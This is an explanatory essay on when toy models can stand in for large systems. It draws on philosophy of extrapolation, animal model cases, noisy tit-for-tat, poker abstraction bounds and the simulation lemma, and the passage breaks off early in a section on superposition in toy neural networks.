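# When small toy models can stand in for large systems, and how to judge the match

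## What is a toy model, and what can it be evidence for?

A toy model is a very simple, highly idealised model that researchers build so that they can understand or measure all of it. Physicists work out a planet's orbit as if the solar system held only that planet and the Sun. Econophysicists, who apply the mathematics of physics to economies, study imaginary traders described only by how much money they have. AI researchers train neural networks small enough to analyse piece by piece. Researchers use toy models because the system they care about is too large, too costly or too dangerous to study directly, and they then have to decide how much of what they found also applies to that system.

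Philosophers of science have studied that decision mainly through cases from physics, economics and medicine, but it also arises in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes many of that field's difficulties as questions about the limits of extrapolation, which means applying findings from one population or system to another.

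Consider a learner driver who practises in an empty car park. The car park is the stand-in, which is whatever people use or study in place of the thing they care about. Ordinary traffic is the target, the real system they want to draw a conclusion about. The learner acquires a strategy, a rule for what to do in each situation that may come up (machine-learning researchers also call this a policy). The car park and the street match on the claim that the learner can stop the car smoothly, because the brakes work the same way in both. They do not match on the claim that the learner gives way correctly at junctions, because the car park has no junctions and no other cars. A match is therefore agreement on one particular claim, and general likeness is neither necessary nor enough. If the learner also stops smoothly in traffic, the result transfers.

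A result has external validity if it holds in the target system as well as in the setting where it was measured. A measurement has construct validity if it captures what the research question is about. For example, a learner driver who has memorised one circuit of a car park may score well on a test of "driving" without being able to drive.

### Kinds of stand-in

Researchers make at least four different substitutions, and each leaves its own gap.

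- A smaller model. Biologists study a yeast cell in place of a human one, and AI researchers study a small network in place of a very large one. The doubt is whether the same mechanisms operate at the larger size.
- A simpler environment. The agent stays the same and its surroundings change, as with the learner in the car park or an AI agent in a simulated office. The doubt is whether it would act the same way elsewhere.
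- A planted behaviour. Geneticists engineer mice to carry a human disease, and AI researchers have borrowed the biologists' term "model organism" for AI models that they deliberately train to misbehave. The doubt is whether a trait that someone installed works like one that arose by itself.
- A simplified description of the same system. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* discusses simple models that let non-experts see which inputs matter most to an opaque machine-learning model. The target of such a description is another model, whereas a scientific toy model usually has some phenomenon in the world as its target. The doubt is whether the description stays accurate on inputs that nobody compared.

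One experiment can combine several of these, and then it has several gaps to close. Laboratory animals are an example. Breeders remove natural variation from a strain so that laboratories can repeat each other's work, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that a highly standardised animal can be less representative of its targets. Some biomedical researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again for this reason. The same entry describes how psychiatric researchers who cannot reproduce a disorder in an animal isolate traits that they can measure across species, such as deficits in working memory, even where the link between the trait and the disorder remains uncertain. That may be a sensible choice, but it makes the evidence depend more on construct validity.

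### Three strengths of claim

How closely a toy model must match the large system depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The weakest claim is that something is possible. If one beginner reverses into a parking bay after ten hours of practice, that shows beginners can do it, whether or not the car park resembles anywhere else. To claim that a beginner could also do it on a busy street, the instructor needs only some reason to think that nothing there prevents it.

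A claim about direction, such as that worn tyres increase a car's stopping distance, is stronger. A dry car park is a poor place to test it, because a tyre with little tread may grip dry tarmac as well as a new tyre, or better, but slides on a wet road. A tester could measure everything correctly in the car park and still get the direction wrong for a rainy street.

The strongest claim gives a value, such as a stopping distance of 14 metres. That value transfers only if the surface, slope, load, speed and tyres all match, or if the tester knows how to correct for each difference.

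Simple arithmetic explains the ordering. Suppose a change affects an outcome by a route that exists in both systems, with effect *a* in the stand-in and *a′* in the target. Suppose the target also has routes that the stand-in lacks, with a combined effect *b*. If the effects add, the total effect in the target is *a′* + *b*.

| Claim | What must hold in the target |
|---|---|
| Something is possible | The shared route exists and nothing closes it off |
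| A change pushes in a given direction | *a′* + *b* has the same sign as *a* |
| A quantity takes a given value | *a′* + *b* equals *a*, or the researcher knows the difference |

A claim about the direction of an effect can thus hold despite a good deal of mismatch between the toy model and the target, as long as the target's extra routes do not outweigh the shared one, but a claim about a value will be wrong with almost any mismatch, except by coincidence. Values are even harder to carry over when effects interact instead of adding, as they often do in practice.

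*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a philosophical study of how drug researchers reason from other organisms to people, finds that qualitative claims require less similarity between the mechanisms than quantitative claims do, and that claims about single components require less than claims about a whole organism. For example, yeast has no bloodstream and makes ergosterol where humans make cholesterol, but the two species share much of the biochemical pathway on which statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, act. Researchers gave four statins to yeast and found that the cells compensated by raising the activity of many genes, which experiments on human cell cultures confirmed. The yeast experiments were informative about the pathway and the possible side effects of statins, but they could not have shown how much the drugs would lower a patient's blood cholesterol.

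How much evidence a claim needs depends on the stakes as well as the strength of the claim. A drug committee may reject a drug on a reasonable suspicion of harm, but it normally needs evidence from human trials to approve one. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization recommended certain unregistered treatments on animal results alone, because leaving patients untreated was sure to be catastrophic.

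### What a false model can explain

A further difficulty is that the people who make toy models know them to be false. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) argues that the kind of understanding such a model offers depends on whether it is based on a well-confirmed theory.

Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model "embedded" if it is a model of a well-confirmed theory. A model of the Sun and one planet, for example, is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. It leaves out the moons and the other planets, and a student can use it to derive that the orbit is approximately an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. To check how much the omissions matter, an astronomer can add the other planets back and recalculate the orbit using the same laws. Because the simplification can be checked, the model can provide what Reutlinger and colleagues call how-actually understanding,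 which means grasping an explanation whose assumptions are true or approximately true.

An "autonomous" toy model has no such theory behind it. The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which agents of two colours are scattered at random over a grid. In a common version, the only rule is that an agent moves to an empty place nearby if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid separates into blocks of one colour, even if the agents would prefer to live in a mixed city. The model assumes that every agent knows its neighbours' colours and can always move, and that income and education make no difference.

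Defenders of the model could say that the missing factors are irrelevant, but that is far from clear for income in a real city. They could instead treat the model as a description of what a city tends to do when nothing else interferes, but then they need to know how this tendency combines with all the others, and no general law of cities specifies this. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that the model gives how-possibly understanding, meaning that it identifies a way segregation could come about but leaves open whether segregation in Detroit did come about that way. They make this claim about only some autonomous models.

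How-possibly understanding has its uses. Schelling's grid is a counterexample to the view that segregation must result from openly racist attitudes. It can also be a step towards a better model, as happened with the Drăgulescu-Yakovenko model of incomes. There, two randomly chosen traders with amounts *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ pool their money and split it at random:

*m*ᵢ(new) = ε(*m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ), *m*ⱼ(new) = (1 − ε)(*m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ)

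where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. If the traders hold 30 and 70 and ε comes out as 0.2, they leave with 20 and 80. Repeated over a large population, this rule reproduces qualitative features of real income distributions, although no real economy works by pooling and splitting. Later modellers let the traders save part of their money, and the result fitted the income data more accurately.

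However, more realism does not always bring more understanding. The sociologist Peter Hedström modelled youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents whose characteristics came from demographic data. Reutlinger and colleagues think this model is so complex that researchers are unlikely to grasp it, so it loses the main advantage of a toy model.

Roberto Fumagalli (2015), in *No Learning from Minimal Models*, argues that researchers learn nothing about a real-world target from a minimal model unless they add information or assumptions about the target. On the strict definition at issue, a minimal model does not resemble the world, obeys no natural laws and isolates no real factors. Till Grüne-Yanoff had argued that such a model can still justify a change of confidence in claims that something is necessary or impossible, but Fumagalli finds no satisfactory account of which property of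 the model could do that. An example of an added assumption is that, to apply Schelling's grid to Chicago, someone has to assume that people there have preferences of roughly the kind in his model and can act on them.

Fumagalli disagrees with Reutlinger and colleagues less than the title *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016) suggests. That paper acknowledges the worry that few scientific models may be strictly minimal, since one can nearly always find some likeness between a model and a target. The abstract of Fumagalli's later *Minimal Models, Minimal Results* accepts that highly idealised models may provide valuable knowledge of what is possible.

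Nguyen (2019), in *It's Not a Game*, argues that a model can be accurate without being similar to its target, because accuracy depends on how the model is interpreted. A map of an underground railway distorts nearly every distance but doesn't mislead anyone who knows how to read it. On Nguyen's reading, Schelling's grid supports the claim that a city is susceptible to segregation if its residents have even weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour. This claim is less precise than the result on the grid, but it applies to many more cities.

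This seems right, but a susceptibility may have no effect. Discrimination by landlords and lenders might have divided a city completely while its residents' mild preferences contributed nothing. Nguyen's statement would still be true of that city, but it would not explain why the city is divided. We also need a way to know whether the interpretation is correct for a given city. Both Nguyen's interpretation and Fumagalli's added information have to come from outside the grid.

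### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers use a stand-in because they cannot learn enough from the target directly. But to justify the stand-in, they need to know that it resembles the target in the ways that affect the result, and if they already knew that much about the target, they would hardly need the stand-in. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

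Trott's review of Steel's book points out a problem with the easiest approach, which is to assume that results carry over from one system to another unless there is a reason to think otherwise. People who know very little about either system will know of very few differences between them, so the inference will look strongest to the people who know least.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Suppose a cause X produces an outcome Y through the stages X → A → B → C → Y. Researchers trace the whole chain in the stand-in, where they can experiment freely. In the target, they examine only the stages where the two systems are likely to differ in ways that matter. Late stages are especially useful because if any relevant difference at A or B would have to show up at C, comparing the systems at C covers A and B too.

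Steel's worked case is aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer in rats but, in the experiments that posed the puzzle, did not do so in mice. Human populations with more exposure to it had more cancer, but that correlation could have had other causes, and no one could ethically run a trial. The issue was whether people respond like rats or like mice. Toxicologists compared how the three species process the compound:

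- In the first phase of metabolism the three species were similar, and the mouse was, if anything, faster.
- In the second phase the mouse detoxified the compound very effectively. Rats and humans did not.
- Further along, the processed compound attached itself to DNA in rat liver cells, and those cells had unusually many mutations of one particular type. Human cells in a dish developed the same type of mutation.

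They concluded that the rat was the better model, even though no one had traced the full chain from exposure to cancer in a living person. Steel's method therefore avoids the circle in this case.

The inference relied on earlier knowledge, however. Population studies had already linked aflatoxin to cancer in humans, and toxicologists knew from experience that metabolism often determines whether a compound is carcinogenic. Without that knowledge, they might have compared only the first phase and found no reason to prefer one animal over the other. The species difference is also less clear than the textbook version suggests, because infant mice have developed cancer from aflatoxin in some studies. And the evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Human cells showed more DNA damage of the relevant kind than rat cells, which would make the effect in rats a lower bound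 for the effect in people. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, and Trott notes that this difference could account for some of the gap.

The 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412 shows what can happen when researchers compare the wrong stage. The drug activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. Its developers tested it on two species of macaque because the part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in macaques and humans. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated, and all six became severely ill from an uncontrolled immune reaction. According to one later explanation, which *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* reports, the cells that drove the reaction in humans carry CD28, but the equivalent monkey cells do not. In the terms used above, the shared route matched almost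 perfectly and *b* was very large. The receptor is also at the start of the chain, and agreement there is weak evidence about later stages.

A failure in the stand-in needs the same scrutiny as a success. In the 1970s Akira Endo and colleagues at Sankyo tested the first statin, compactin, on rats and saw almost no effect on blood cholesterol. The company nearly dropped the drug. Endo kept studying how it worked and found that the rat's liver compensated by producing more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. That suggested compactin would work in species without this response, and it did lower cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. So the rat is a bad stand-in for humans on statins, although it is a good one on aflatoxin. Dogs responded to compactin, but in early experiments a high-cholesterol diet led to diseased arteries in rabbits and not in dogs or rats. No species is a good model in general,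 and a species' success as a model for one question is weak evidence that it will suit another.

Researchers who cannot find the right stage to compare can test many different stand-ins. If a result holds in animals with very different physiology, it is unlikely to be due to the quirks of a single species. This works only if the animals differ from humans in different ways. Tests in two closely related monkeys that both lack a receptor found on human cells will give the same wrong result. When one species gives a different result from the rest, finding out why can be more useful than getting another matching result, as it was with Endo's rats.

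Philosophers still dispute how widely Steel's method applies. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, deny that extrapolation requires evidence about mechanisms. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, finds that the methods econometricians have proposed for carrying results from one population to another run into the same circle. They require so much information about the target population that a researcher could work out the effect from that information alone. Khosrowi also doubts that process tracing will help much in typical economic cases.

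Economies have the added problem that acting on them can change how they work, so even a perfect description of an economy can be wrong after an intervention. Steel's example, which Trott quotes, is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But growing two crops meant harvesting faster, so landowners rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. Wages fell, and richer families cut back on the feasts and bonuses they had used to secure workers for the next season.

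## When does a strategy found in a small game work in the full game?

The irrigation project's effect on the Malaysian village depended on how landowners and labourers responded to it. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, in which each person's result depends on other people's choices. Its models are often simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much error a simplification introduces, which is rarely possible with rats or cities.

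### Tit-for-tat with and without mistakes

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the same two people play many rounds, cooperating can lead to a higher total, because each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

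Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Each entry played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and the entry with the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat came first among 14 entries and then again among 63. Axelrod credited its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it is not designed to outscore its opponent, and it is easy to understand.

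In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues repaired the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. The entry that originally came second now came twelfth. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, tit-for-tat remained hard to beat as long as the original entries made up most of the field. Its victory therefore depended partly on which opponents people happened to submit.

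The tournaments also left out mistakes. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat, and each very occasionally makes the wrong move by accident. They cooperate until one of them slips. If Ann defects by mistake, Bob copies her defection in the next round while she copies his cooperation, and in the round after that they swap. They now take turns getting 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 each, until there is another mistake:

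- If the player who was due to defect cooperates by mistake, both have cooperated, and they go back to earning 3 a round.
- If the player who was due to cooperate defects by mistake, both have defected, and they go on defecting for 1 a round. The next mistake starts the alternation again.

Ann and Bob are equally likely to slip, so each alternation is equally likely to end in cooperation or in defection. The periods between mistakes also have the same average length whatever the players are doing. In the long run they therefore spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, and the average payoff is

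½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes average 2.25 points per round, the same as two players who toss coins to choose their moves. Rarer mistakes delay the fall to this average but don't change it. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the expected payoff in round *n* is 2.25 + *r*ⁿ − *r*²ⁿ/4, where *r* = 1 − 2ε. With one mistake in 100 moves, the expected payoff has fallen to 2.27 by round 200. With one in 1,000, it is still 2.81, so a short experiment could miss most of the loss. Games in Axelrod's second tournament lasted 151 moves on average.

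Several other strategies recover from mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes ignores a defection. If each player ignores one defection in three, a run of alternating defections lasts three rounds on average, and the long-run payoff approaches 3 as mistakes become rarer. Contrite tit-for-tat accepts the punishment for its own accidental defection without retaliating. Pavlov cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round, so after one mistake two Pavlov players both defect once and then cooperate again. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and they recommended the contrite version against players who had.

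These remedies also depend on details of the game. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) studied a version in which the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, as when two vampire bats share food on different nights. In that version, a single mistake sends two Pavlov players into a repeating six-turn cycle. A strategy called Firm But Fair, which defects only after it cooperated and the other player defected, recovers from a mistake in the turn-taking game but not in the simultaneous one.

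The noiseless tournaments support the claim that reciprocity can sustain cooperation, because generous reciprocity still does so when players make mistakes, but they do not support the more specific advice to always copy the other player's last move. The example also shows that a tiny feature left out of a model can have a large effect if its consequences persist.

### How game abstraction works

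Designers of poker programs leave out some of the game's features because the full game is too large to solve. The version of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em used in computer poker competitions has about 10¹⁶⁵ nodes in its game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of deals and bets. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes the usual method, called game abstraction, in three steps.

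1. Make a smaller game. The designer merges situations that call for similar play, such as holding a pair of aces and holding a pair of kings, or drops some of the available actions, such as all but three or four bet sizes.
2. Solve the smaller game. A program looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of strategies such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In practice it usually finds an approximate one.
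3. Carry the strategy back. In the full game, the program finds the group to which its present situation belongs and plays as it would have played in the small game.

Carrying the strategy back is harder if the opponent makes a bet that the small game does not contain. Suppose the small game allows a bet equal to the pot and an all-in bet of nine times the pot, and the opponent bets five times the pot. The program has to treat this as one of the two bets it knows. Since five is halfway between one and nine, it might choose between them with equal probability, but a bet of five times the pot is strategically much closer to going all in. A formula by Sam Ganzfried and Sandholm gives the probability of treating a bet *x* as the smaller known bet *A* instead of the larger known bet *B*, with all bets measured in pots:

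(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) / ((*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*))

Here that probability is 8/48, so the program treats the bet as pot-sized one time in six. Sandholm still called this translation a significant weakness of the whole approach, because an opponent who chose bet sizes cleverly could exploit even the best no-limit programs of the time.

To judge the result, researchers need a measure of how good a strategy is in the full game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the game has a value *v*\*, which is what the first player wins on average if both play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which its worst result falls short of that value. For a strategy σ of the first player,

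exploitability(σ) = *v*\* − min over τ of *u*(σ, τ)

where *u*(σ, τ) is the first player's average winnings when the opponent plays τ. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and someone who plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time loses 0.25 a game to an opponent who always plays paper. That person's exploitability is 0.25, even if no actual opponent notices the pattern. A tournament score, by contrast, measures performance against whoever took part.

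### What the guarantees depend on

Abstraction sometimes loses nothing. Before any shared cards appear in Texas hold'em, the ace and king of hearts are as strong as the ace and king of spades, so a program can treat them as one hand. Andrew Gilpin and Sandholm proved that if the merged situations are strategically equivalent in this way, an equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the full game. Their result covers "games of ordered signals", which are, roughly, games where chance deals information such as cards, players see each other's moves, and the ranking of the cards decides who wins. The result made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a poker game whose game tree has 3.1 billion nodes.

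Exact equivalences are too rare to shrink the largest games enough. In Texas hold'em, merging equivalent suits reduces 1,326 starting hands to 169, but it still leaves 2.4 billion combinations of private and shared cards in the last betting round (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*). Designers therefore also merge situations that are only similar, so they need to know how much this can weaken the resulting strategy.

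Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, derive an upper limit on the cost from three differences between the situations that a designer merges:

- how much the payoffs differ at corresponding endings;
- how much the probabilities of later chance events differ, such as the next card;
- how much the situations differ in the relative likelihood of the hidden states they might contain, such as the opponent's possible hands.

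The bound multiplies errors in probability by the largest payoff at stake, weights each error by how likely play is to reach it, and adds up the errors over the player's successive decisions. Longer games can therefore accumulate more error. The weighting matters when two hands rarely give different results. For example, a pair of aces and a pair of kings beat almost the same hands, but their results differ against at least one. A bound that used only the largest difference would treat aces and kings as no more alike than aces and twos. In experiments on a small poker game with dice, the bound ranged from about the size of the measured error to about a hundred times that size.

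Similar payoffs do not guarantee that a strategy found in the small game will work in the full game. Kroer and Sandholm give an example in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*. A coin flip puts two players in one of two rooms. Player 1 chooses left or right, and then player 2 decides whether player 1 gets 10 or nothing. In one room, player 2 has a tiny incentive to reward left and refuse right, and in the other room the incentives are reversed. Because the possible payoffs are almost identical in the two rooms, a designer might merge player 1's two decisions into one. Player 1 then cannot choose differently in each room and earns 5 on average from any strategy, compared with 10 in the full game. Making player 2's incentives smaller does not reduce this loss.

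The earlier bounds exclude this case by requiring that corresponding endings follow the same moves by the opponent. Kroer and Sandholm note that the best practical abstraction methods do not meet that requirement. Their formula for the error does not need it and is exact, but it depends on the strategies in use, including how often they reach each part of the full game. The formula is therefore better for explaining the loss from a given strategy than for predicting which abstraction to choose. This is a mild form of the extrapolator's circle, because the most accurate guarantee requires the most knowledge of the target.

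### Why more detail can make a strategy worse

A more detailed small game does not always give a better strategy. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and a second round follows. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher private card wins.

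Waugh and colleagues restricted what each player could see. In the view they call JQ.K, a player can recognize a king but cannot tell a jack from a queen. In J.Q.K, the player can tell all three apart. In both views, the player knows only whether the shared card makes a pair. The full view has no such restrictions. For each combination of views, they solved the restricted game, took the first player's strategy and calculated its exploitability in the full game in millibets, or thousandths of a two-chip bet. A player who never bets and folds to every bet can lose no more than the one-chip entry fee, or 500 millibets a hand, so several of the strategies in the table are poor.

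| First player's view in the small game | Opponent sees everything | Opponent sees JQ.K | Opponent sees J.Q.K |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQ.K | 69.0 | 272.2 | 274.1 |
| J.Q.K | 55.2 | 401.3 | 359.9 |
| Full | 0.0 | 348.9 | 491.0 |

If the opponent in the small game has the full view, exploitability falls as the first player's view improves. But if the opponent has the JQ.K view, giving the first player the full view raises exploitability from 272.2 to 348.9 millibets a hand. Improving both players' views from JQ.K to J.Q.K, as poker teams do when they get more computing power, raises it from 272.2 to 359.9.

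Part of this is bad luck. A restricted game can have many equilibria that are equally good within it but not in the full game, and the solver returns whichever it reaches first. Waugh and colleagues therefore also looked for the least exploitable equilibrium of each restricted game. For the player with the full view against a JQ.K opponent, that equilibrium had an exploitability of 290.3, so the solver's choice accounts for about three-quarters of the increase from 272.2, and the rest would remain even with the best choice. Finding the least exploitable equilibrium takes about as much work as solving a game in which the opponent has no restrictions, so it is not practical for large games.

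A game with only a few moves shows what goes wrong. The numbers are the row player's winnings, which the column player pays.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player's best strategy is to play B eight times in nine, which guarantees an average of 5⅓. Suppose a designer's small game contains only B and c. The row player has to play B, which always wins at least 5 in the full game. Now the designer adds A. The opponent can still only play c, against which A wins 8 and B wins 5, so the solver chooses A every time. In the full game, the opponent answers with d and the row player gets nothing. Adding A let the solver exploit a weakness that the real opponent does not have. Similarly, in the poker experiment, a player who sees everything can profit from an opponent who confuses jacks with queens, but the full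 game has no such opponent.

Adding options for the opponent to the small game can also make its solution worse in the full game. If the column player has only a and b, the row player can win 7 by playing B at least 5/8 of the time. Every strategy in this range guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game, and one of them is the best strategy for that game. If c is added, the solution changes to playing B 6/11 of the time, which guarantees only about 3.27 in the full game. The row player now plays A more often to guard against c, but A does badly against d, which the small game still leaves out.

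Waugh and colleagues also restricted bets instead of cards, in a version of Leduc hold'em where players choose the size of their bets, and again found that adding detail to the small game does not always make its strategy harder to exploit. With all-in bets only, exploitability was 238.0 millibets. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised it to 373.3, and allowing four bet sizes lowered it to 94.0.

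Refinement is safe on one condition, that the small game leaves the opponent unrestricted. The solver then looks for the strategy with the best worst-case result against every possible opponent in the full game. If the first player gets more information or more actions, all the old strategies are still available, so the best worst-case result can only improve or stay the same. Even a coarse strategy can do well under this condition. A player who cannot see their own card until the shared card arrives, but who prepared for an unrestricted opponent, has an exploitability of 219.3, which is lower than in any row of the table where the opponent has a restricted view. However, the small game must represent all of the opponent's options, which is usually infeasible in the games that need abstraction most.

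Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Waugh and colleagues had not designed Leduc hold'em or its abstractions to produce such failures, so they expected similar ones to be common in larger poker games. Sandholm reports that in Texas hold'em, finer abstractions have generally produced programs that play better against other programs and are less exploitable. Fu and colleagues call the failures rare. Libratus, a program that used abstraction and solved parts of the game again during play, beat four top professionals.

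More recent work also suggests that more detail usually helps in poker. In *Abstraction Agent*, Li and Huang (2026) had a language model read the rules of a game and propose features for grouping hands. As the number of groups rose from 20 to 100, exploitability fell from 4.4% to 0.4% of the pot in one Texas hold'em endgame and from 13.6% to 1.0% in another. The program formed each set of groups separately instead of subdividing the previous one, so this is not quite a test of refinement. The results also don't guarantee that any particular increase in detail will help, which is why Li and Huang calculated exploitability in the full endgame instead of inferring it from the number of groups.

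The kind of detail a small game keeps can matter more than the amount. Many poker programs group hands by their present and future chances of winning and ignore how the hand developed in earlier rounds. Fu and colleagues found that in the last round of Texas hold'em, this approach can distinguish at most 20,687 classes of hand, compared with about 639 million when it also uses the earlier rounds. They wanted to measure the effect on play in a game small enough to solve, but the usual toy poker games have at most two betting rounds, and the loss becomes serious only later. They therefore designed a three-round game, and in it, strategies that ignored the earlier rounds were considerably more exploitable. Anyone who had tested the method only on a two-round game could have concluded that ignoring earlier rounds was nearly harmless.

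### Problems with only one decision-maker

If a game has no opponent, the designer cannot leave out an opponent's options, so refining an abstraction cannot cause the failure that Waugh and colleagues found, provided the solver scores each strategy using the true probabilities of chance events. But a simulator may have those probabilities wrong, and the designer then needs to know how far its errors can affect the result.

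The standard model here is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value *V* of a strategy is its expected total of discounted rewards. If every reward is between 0 and 1, *V* is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

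The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, limits how wrong a simulator can be about that value. Let ε_r be the largest error in its rewards, over all states and actions. Let ε_p be the largest error in its transition probabilities, measured as total variation, which is the biggest difference between the true and simulated probabilities of landing in any given set of states. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard version of the lemma gives, for any strategy,

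|*V*(simulated) − *V*(real)| ≤ ε_r/(1 − γ) + γε_p/(1 − γ)²

The first term adds up the reward errors over time. The second is larger because an error in the transition probabilities can put the agent in the wrong state at any step, which may affect all its later rewards.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and reward and transition errors of 0.01 each, the reward term is 0.01/0.01 = 1 and the transition term is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99. The bound is their sum, 100, which rules nothing out because values can only lie between 0 and 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same errors give a useful bound of 1 in a possible range of 10. To get a bound of 1 at a discount factor of 0.99, both errors would have to fall to 0.0001. Some versions measure transition error as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation, so the transition term must then be halved.

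The bound is somewhat pessimistic, but the worst-case error in the example is still large. Suppose a simulated machine earns 1 at every step forever, while the real one earns 0.99 and has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down permanently. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 0.99/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 49.75. A sharper argument shows that this gap of 50.25 is the largest that errors of this size can produce. An agent who uses the simulator to choose a strategy can fall short of the best one by up to twice the largest error in value, because the simulator may overestimate the chosen strategy and underestimate a better one.

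The same reasoning applies to state abstraction, which merges states of a decision process. Merging loses nothing if, for every action, the merged states give the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group of states. A delivery robot can ignore the colour of the doors it passes if colour affects neither its deliveries nor its route. If the merged states are only approximately alike, the largest differences between them take the place of ε_r and ε_p.

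### When nobody can write down the target

All these guarantees compare a small system with a full one that somebody has specified. A poker designer can list the legal bets and calculate the probability of every card. But Sandholm points out that some games are too large or too difficult to write down, and that any model of a real situation as a game is an abstraction. Nobody has a full specification of an auction or a labour market to compare the model with.

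The guarantees then omit anything the modeller has not thought of. Someone who analysed tit-for-tat without considering mistakes would enter zero for the transition error, and the simulation lemma would give a bound of zero. With one mistake in 100 moves, the true transition error is about 0.02, which is enough to make the bound useless for a long game. The mathematics is correct in both cases, but the modeller has to supply the right error. A missing action is worse, because the modeller's table has no row for its effects.

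Observing the real system can reveal some of the simulator's errors, but only in states that people have visited. Applying the lemma requires the largest error in any state the strategy might reach, and a strategy chosen in a simulator may reach unusual ones. Solvers tend to choose actions that look profitable, even when they look that way only because the simulator is wrong, as when the solver in the small matrix game switched to A. An error rate measured during ordinary behaviour can therefore be too low for the strategy that someone eventually uses. The same problem affects simulated environments for language models, where designers cannot list everything a system might encounter in use.

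Researchers can instead test the strategy in the full game. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where all bets have a fixed size, they can compute the opponent that does the most damage to a strategy, and so measure its exploitability directly instead of relying on a bound. Where the game has no complete description, they can only try the strategy against particular opponents or in particular conditions. Such trials can reveal a weakness, such as a loss of 50 millibets a hand to one opponent, but even if a hundred opponents win nothing, an untested one might still beat the strategy.

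## Do mechanisms and regularities found in tiny networks hold in large ones?

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers can read every number inside a network, and when it has only a few thousand parameters, they can sometimes work out what all of them do. Language models have billions, so researchers often look in them for mechanisms they first understood in a small network.

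In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Ziming Liu (2026) points out that AI researchers can simplify the network, the data it learns from, or both. If a result fails to carry over, the reason may be that large networks work differently or that real data differ from the toy data. Liu recommends moving from the toy to the real system one change at a time to see which change affects the result.

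### Superposition

Some neurons in language models respond to several unrelated properties of a text. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog.

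Their toy network only has to reproduce its input. It receives the values of *n* features, compresses them into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the original values:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of numbers with one column per feature, and each column is the direction in which the network stores that feature. The same table turned on its side, *W*ᵀ, reads the features back. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of constants. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the average over many inputs of

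Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

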